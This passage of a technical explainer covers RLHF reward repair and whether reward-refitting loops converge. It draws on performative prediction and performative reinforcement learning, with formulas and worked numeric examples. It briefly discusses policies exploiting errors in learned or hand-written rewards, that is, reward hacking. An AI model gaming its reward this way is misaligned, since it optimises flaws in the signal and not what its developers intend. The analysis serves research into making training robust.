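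A correction can fix a wrongly ranked pair by raising the reward of the preferred behaviour or lowering the reward of the other. The method favours lowering, since many hand-written rewards fail by overrating some behaviour. It also discourages corrections to pairs that the hand-written reward already ranks correctly. Both biases weaken over time, in case the original reward was wrong in some other way. Without them, the repaired reward overrated poor actions taken by the reference policy.

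Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the repair method on pandemic control, blood glucose, traffic and a gridworld, with simulated judges and three runs each. After two updates, it beat every alternative in every environment except traffic, where it tied with learning a reward from scratch. The final policy was better than the reference policy in all four. The method also beat training on the unrepaired reward with the penalties Laidlaw and colleagues proposed. But in the glucose task, further training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so a repaired reward may need more repairs as the policy moves.

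### Does the loop settle?

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Similarly, in RLHF, the reward shapes the policy, and the policy produces the data for the next reward. A model is performatively stable if refitting it on the data it produces gives the same model.

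Their condition for reaching such a point uses three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data distribution shifts for each unit of change in the model's parameters. The smoothness ℓ limits how much that shift changes the gradient of the loss, and the strong convexity m measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the parameters change by d, the gradient changes by at most ℓεd, so the best fit moves by at most ℓεd/m. Each refit therefore multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εℓ/m, and the loop converges if

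ε < m/ℓ.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that convergence isn't guaranteed if the loss isn't smooth or strongly convex, or if the data are too sensitive to the deployed model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that some problems have no stable point.

In the variety example, where U = 2p(1 − p), the loop of refitting and optimizing can fail even when every reward is exact. With a KL penalty whose reference stays at p = 0.2, and full optimization between refits, the policy eventually settles when the coefficient is 1 but never settles when it is below about 0.9. With a coefficient of 0.5, p ends up alternating between about 0.008 and 0.93, although the best policy under the penalty has p = 0.38. Moving the policy only part of the way to the optimum before each refit would prevent these swings.

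The conditions for convergence generally don't hold in RLHF. Wolf and colleagues point out that a small change in the reward can greatly change the policy that PPO produces. With their KL coefficient of 0.0001, changing the reward gap between two responses by 0.01 would multiply the ratio of the responses' probabilities under the optimal policy by exp(100), although actual training stops far short of that. The Bradley–Terry loss isn't strongly convex either, because adding a constant to every reward leaves it unchanged. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues saw several alternative methods swing between good and bad policies as more preferences were collected, which they attribute to the same sensitivity.

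### Why the settling point may not be the best policy

Even if repeated refitting converges, the final model may not have the lowest possible error. In a simplified version of an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ, and the model predicts 0.5 + θ. Starting from θ = 0, refitting gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches 0.25. There the predicted probability matches the coin's, and the average squared error is 0.1875. But θ = 0.333 has a lower error, 0.1833, because a more confident prediction makes the coin more predictable. Refitting doesn't reach this value because each refit treats the data as fixed, ignoring how a new θ changes the coin.

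Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal models are close when the loss is strongly convex and the data aren't very sensitive to the model. This closeness doesn't always ensure good performance, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs problems in which repeated refitting converges to the worst model.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extends the framework to agents whose policies change their rewards and surroundings. In one of its examples, action *a* has a reward of 0.5 − εθ and action *b* has a reward of 0.5 + εθ, where θ is the probability of choosing *a*. A policy that always chooses *b* is stable because both actions then have a reward of 0.5. But if ε is 0.2, choosing *a* 25% of the time would raise the average reward to 0.525, because choosing *a* raises the reward for *b*.

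The difference is a missing term in the marginal reward. If the objective is U(π) = Σ_y π(y) · r_π(y), where the rewards r_π themselves depend on the policy, then the marginal reward is

g(y) = r_π(y) + Σ_z π(z) · ∂r_π(z)/∂π(y).

Repeated retraining uses only r_π(y). At θ = 0 in the example, r_π(y) is the same for a and b, but the full marginal reward is 0.2 higher for a. If U is concave and the developer refits the full marginal reward, any point where the loop settles without a penalty is the best policy.

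Mandal and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if a quadratic penalty on the occupancy measure is strong enough:

λ > 12 · S^(3/2) · (2ε_r + 5S·ε_p) / (1 − γ)⁴.

Here S is the number of states, γ is the discount factor, and ε_r and ε_p measure how strongly the rewards and the transitions between states respond to the policy. With 100 states, γ = 0.99 and fixed transitions, λ must exceed 2.4 trillion times ε_r. With a penalty that strong, the reward would usually have almost no effect on the policy, so the theorem shows that regularization can stabilize the loop but doesn't give a practical value for λ. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), all earlier work on these problems aimed for a stable policy, which may not be the best one.

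In RLHF, the refitting loop has a stable reward if each response has a fixed true score that the reward model can represent and the comparisons cover every response the policy might give. The best policy for that reward is then also the best policy for the true objective. Large reward models and pooled comparisons bring training closer to this case, but neither guarantees that the data include the errors a future policy will exploit.

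Refitting the reward on comparisons between the current policy and a reference policy gives a weaker guarantee, but doesn't require recovering the whole score. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that once the policy stops changing between refits, it is at least as good as the reference policy. If it were worse, the latest comparisons would favour the reference policy's behaviour, and refitting the reward to them would change the policy. The proof assumes noise-free judgements that compare each run with optimal behaviour, and a reward that fits all of them.
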